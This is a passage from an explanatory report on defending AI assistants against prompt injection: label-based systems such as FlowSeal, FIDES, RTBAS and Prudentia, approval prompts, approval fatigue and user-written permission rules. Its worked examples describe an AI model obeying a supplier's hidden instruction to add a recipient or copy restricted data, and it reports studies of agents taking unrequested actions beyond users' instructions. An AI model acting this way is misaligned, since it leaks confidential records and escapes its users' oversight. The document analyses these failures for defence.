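AgentDojo mainly measures how many tasks an agent can no longer complete when it distrusts what it reads. Shim and colleagues used FlowSeal to test how protecting confidential records affects task completion. Their agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the attackers talked to it directly rather than planting instructions.

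Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. The researchers' own three attacks extracted between 0.5% and 2.3% of the items from FlowSeal, compared with at least 43.8% from a prompt-based defence. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of the legitimate tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best prompt-based defence in the comparison.

But those legitimate tasks needed no confidential data. A typical one asks for general advice about supporting someone's mental health, without asking for that person's diagnosis. FlowSeal could complete such a task while keeping every protected record secret, so the 72.4% doesn't measure what happens when a recipient should receive a protected record.

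In a separate test, Shim and colleagues rewrote the requests so that the agent should share the record, and had the record's owner agree whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items it should have, while four prompt-based defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. The researchers attribute the difference to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. This result is more relevant to a request like Priya's, which depends on confidential sources.

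They also replaced FlowSeal's separate checking model with fixed rules. One rule blocked every message to an unknown recipient once the agent had read protected records. This reduced utility to zero, because all the recipients were unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for permission. Allowing these messages raised utility to 79.4%, but 24.9% of the protected items leaked under one of the attacks. Without the checking model, label creep would have made a strictly enforced policy useless on these tasks.

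### Running costs

Separation also takes more computing, though researchers have measured this less carefully than utility. Under one attack, FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and the reported time by 37%, compared with an undefended agent. Much of the extra work came from the agent rewriting blocked messages and trying again. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, a run with FlowSeal cost $0.052, against $0.042 with a defence that only advised the agent.

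Costa and colleagues don't report running costs for FIDES, but they acknowledge that its queries to the quarantined model add time and use more tokens. The tested version ran these queries and its tool calls one at a time. Both could run in batches, so a commercial version should be faster. Girrens and Wang don't report running costs for SPA either. SPA calls its planning model only once per request, which should save some time, but if the plan is rejected, the user gets no result from that call.

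## What separation asks of users and administrators

When label checks block a legitimate task, the assistant can often still finish it by asking a person for permission. The FIDES utility figures don't include tasks finished this way, because nobody was there to approve the blocked calls. But someone has to read each prompt, and before that someone has to label the company's data and decide which actions need a prompt.

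In the 1975 paper that set out least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder also called for an interface simple enough that, in the words quoted by *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They added that people make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches their own picture of what needs protecting. Priya thinks in terms of people, such as Tom, who is allowed to know the board's limit, and the supplier, who isn't. If the assistant asks her whether to "release #read_emails_0 into a trusted context", she has to work out what that means for Tom and the supplier, and she may well click yes without working it out.

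### What an approver has to see

To judge an action, Priya needs to know what the assistant will do, who will receive the result, which data went into it, and what prompted it. Suppose the model has followed the supplier's hidden instruction and added the supplier to the message for Tom. Two prompts could describe the same email:

| | Vague prompt | Informative prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | "Send the Arden summary?" | Send one email |
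| Recipients | Not shown | Tom, from the company directory; a second address, which appears only in the supplier's email |
| Data | Not shown | Supplier's email, board paper and team chat; the second recipient may not read the board paper or the chat |
| Source | Not shown | Priya's request names Tom; the assistant added the second address after reading the supplier's email |

Priya would approve the vague prompt, since she did ask for an Arden summary. The informative prompt makes the second address hard to miss. If the model had ignored the hidden instruction, the prompt would list only Tom's address, and she would just have to decide whether he may know what the supplier offered.

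The software can get the action and the recipients from the tool call, and the data from the labels. The source is harder to determine, because nothing records why the model added an address. The software can report where the address appears, which strongly suggests the source but doesn't prove it. Even the informative prompt wouldn't help if the email had made the assistant leave out Sam's warning, because every row would look right and Priya would have to reread the chat to notice the omission.

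The model shouldn't write the approval prompt, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may describe the resulting action as routine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) includes tests with a simulated approver that treats any agent-written text in the prompt as true. It also tests designs that tie the approval to the action's actual effect. In the benchmark's Slack tasks, some attacks still got past those designs through web fetches, which the policy allowed without approval.

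Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much it helps to improve approval prompts. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, so the prompt looks fine unless it shows how the agent made the file.

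Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
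| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Rearranging the information may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Rearranging made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where both fuller prompts led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

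These tasks resemble Priya's. Even when the prompt showed all the details, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the vague prompt. Real employees would probably do worse, because they rarely see a malicious request and have less reason to look for one.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. When Claude presented plans for approval instead, users rejected 39% of the plans.

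Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure security. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

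Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers were working in a test environment, where they had little to lose. The figure could be higher or lower for office work. Priya can understand an email to Tom more easily than many people can understand a shell command, and she would see fewer prompts in a day. But a leak in an email may be one number in a sensible paragraph, which is harder to spot than a dangerous command. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for email approvals. The decline over a long session seems more likely to carry over, because it probably has more to do with attention than with code.

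Users also avoid being asked for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

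In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default approver for many Claude Code users. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text in a file can't influence it directly. Without those results, it also lacks some information about where the details in a tool call came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

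An early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. In October, the company announced that it would extend the classifier to most of its Claude apps, although the published data covers only coding. The classifier is probably an improvement on a tired user, but the last check before an action is then another model that will sometimes be wrong.

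### Asking only when a rule fails

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, reduce the number of prompts by using labels to decide when to ask. Their system divides the context into regions, each with a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and goes through these steps before the model requests a tool:

1. A screener picks out the regions that matter for the next step. One version of the screener is a second language model. The other is a small neural network that uses measurements of a model's attention to each region.
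2. The software combines the labels of those regions.
3. It hides every region whose label doesn't fit within the combined label.
4. The model writes the tool call from the text that remains.
5. The software compares the combined label with the tool's rule. If the call obeys the rule, it runs, and otherwise the user has to confirm it.

For Priya's lunch reminder, the screener should pick only her own sentence. The software would hide the Arden sources, and the reminder could go to the team without a prompt. The summary for Tom needs all three sources, so its label would break the rule and the software would prompt Priya.

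The screener can make mistakes without letting restricted text bypass the check, because the combined label covers everything the model can see. Priya gets a needless question if the screener picks too many regions, and the model may lack something it needs if the screener picks too few. An attacker's text might still influence which regions it picks, since it reads all of them.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No user confirmed calls in these runs, and RTBAS skipped any call that broke a rule. It stopped every attack that violated the policy. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. Slack tasks were affected most, with utility of 22% and 33%, because many involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. RTBAS would normally ask the user for confirmation in those tasks.

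To count unnecessary confirmation requests, the researchers wrote 37 test cases about payments, flights and shopping, and decided by hand which tool calls should need confirmation. A system that asked about every call asked needlessly in 29.7% of cases. RTBAS did so in 8.1% with the language-model screener and 16.2% with the attention-based one. With either screener, it also failed to ask in 10.8% of cases where it should have. The paper swaps the definitions of the two error rates, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which. The test measured only when the system asks, not how well people answer.

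### Counting interventions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of label checks. Those tests compared a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. A cautious company would have someone approve the unprotected agent's actions, but the tests didn't count that work. Several of the researchers also built FIDES, so they have an interest in the argument, but their argument seems right for any company that would otherwise require approvals.

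They propose two measures. Let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in task i that a person has to approve:

- *Human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks the agent completes.
- *TCR@k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k. TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks that needed no approval.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the main model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Before revealing hidden text to itself, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. The AgentDojo results with GPT-5 were:

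| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, asking about every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asking only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed fewer than one approval for every ten tasks it completed. Its extra planning takes more computing. With GPT-4o, an average workspace task cost about 3.9 US cents with Prudentia and 1.7 with FIDES.

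Prudentia reduces approvals partly by changing what the user approves. If a user wants the assistant to work through ten tasks listed in an email, an ordinary system may need ten approvals, while Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse the email once.

But a single endorsement can cover too much. If Priya endorses the supplier's email because the offer looks genuine, she also endorses the small grey type under the signature. Under the lenient policy from the FIDES tests, which Kolluri and colleagues reused, the assistant could then send the supplier the board's limit without asking her again. Ten separate approvals would be tedious, but one of them would show her the supplier's address. Kolluri and colleagues saw a similar problem with confidential data and left out blanket declassification, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

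No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one, but the studies of approval prompts give good reason to doubt that. Prudentia's numbers still matter because someone who sees seven prompts might read them more carefully than someone who sees 52, though the tests did not measure whether people do.

### Rules that users write

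One study suggests that people don't necessarily answer permission prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. The assistant took those seven on its own initiative, without any planted instruction.

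One group approved or denied every action. Another group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that judged every action. Once Yan included the time spent writing rules, the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

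The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for the people who judged everything. Selection could explain part of this gap, because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts for that category. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers saw the lounge pass, and 61.3% of them approved it, compared with 32.4% of the other group. Perhaps writing a rule makes people feel they have already dealt with the risk.

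The study has weaknesses. Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended. Also, approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake; nearly everyone, for example, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

Plain-language rules also have to be translated into decisions about specific tools. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about leaving this kind of translation to users. Yan tested giving it to a language model, which reads each tool's description and decides what kind of action the tool performs. In a simulation where the user had chosen "never" for each kind of action in turn, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

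People disagree about what an assistant's rules should be, so one set written by an administrator would not suit everybody. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Wu and others in which 203 American adults set permissions for an imagined assistant. The same person would often share a type of data with one app and refuse it to another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone.

A model could try to learn each person's preferences. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), personalised models matched users' decisions about mobile app permissions 70.42% of the time. Agreement rose after users reconsidered the cases where they and the model had disagreed, but in rare cases the model made a less safe choice than the user. Companies may need less personalisation, because information such as the board's limit belongs to Priya's employer, and her preferences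 shouldn't decide who sees it.

### Labelling old files

Zhong and colleagues expect that developers will have to supply the labels that label checks rely on. This may be manageable for email, because one rule per field covers every message the tool returns.

A shared drive with ten years of files is harder to label. Software can derive permitted readers from each file's current sharing settings, but if a file is shared too widely, its label will list too many readers. Possible writers are harder to identify, because an edit history shows only who saved a paragraph.

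The author of a file knows most about it but may have left the company. An administrator can label a whole site at once without knowing what is in it. If a company had 200,000 old files and a person needed 30 seconds to label each, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A classifier could do a first pass much faster and leave the doubtful files to people, though it would mislabel some.

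Most companies would therefore start with many unlabelled files, and the software needs a rule for them. A permissive default treats them as public and trusted, as RTBAS does with unlabelled regions. If Lee forgot to label the board paper, the assistant could send the £4.6 million limit to the supplier. No check would fail, so the company might never learn that the label was missing.

A strict default treats an unlabelled file as confidential and untrusted. If only Lee counted as a permitted reader of the board paper, Priya's summary for Tom would fail, and she would complain. Her complaint is a better way to discover a missing label, as long as this doesn't happen too often. An administrator who gets forty complaints a week may switch off the check or write an exception broad enough to stop them.

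Hossain and colleagues measured something similar with a monitor that can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete. They removed part of the records and had the software block every unknown case. The agent then completed 76.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 83.3% with full records. Harmful actions rose only from six to eight in 120 runs, so the strict rule kept most of the protection, and the main effect of the missing records was fewer completed tasks. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is missing, which recovers some of the lost work but adds prompts.

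A company can set different defaults for different uses. It could let the assistant summarise unlabelled files for anyone who can already open them, and require a label only before their contents leave the company or trigger an action. Priya could then read a summary of the board paper on her own screen whether or not Lee had labelled it.

### Whether protection should be optional

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is optional, and Microsoft's rule against outside email is off by default. There is a reasonable case for this, since strict protection by default would remove features from everyone, while advanced attackers probably target few people. Users who never wanted a restriction also look for ways around it, as the Claude Code settings suggest. A company that lets executives and finance staff opt in can protect them without making everyone else's assistant worse.

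But the people most exposed may not turn the protection on. EchoLeak needed only an email to someone who used Copilot at work, and Priya has no reason to think of herself as a target. The choice also affects other people. If she turns on a strict mode and Tom doesn't, an attacker can still go after the board paper through Tom's assistant, and the company would bear the loss.

Administrators can make some of these choices for their staff, but a small firm may have no administrator. Vendors clearly expect defaults to matter. For example, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode, and gave large customers' administrators time to review the change first.

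The argument for making a protection optional is strongest when the protection removes something people use every day, as blocking all outside email would, and much weaker when few people would notice the restriction. Priya would lose very little if her assistant never loaded images from unknown servers, and she shouldn't have to know about EchoLeak to get that protection.
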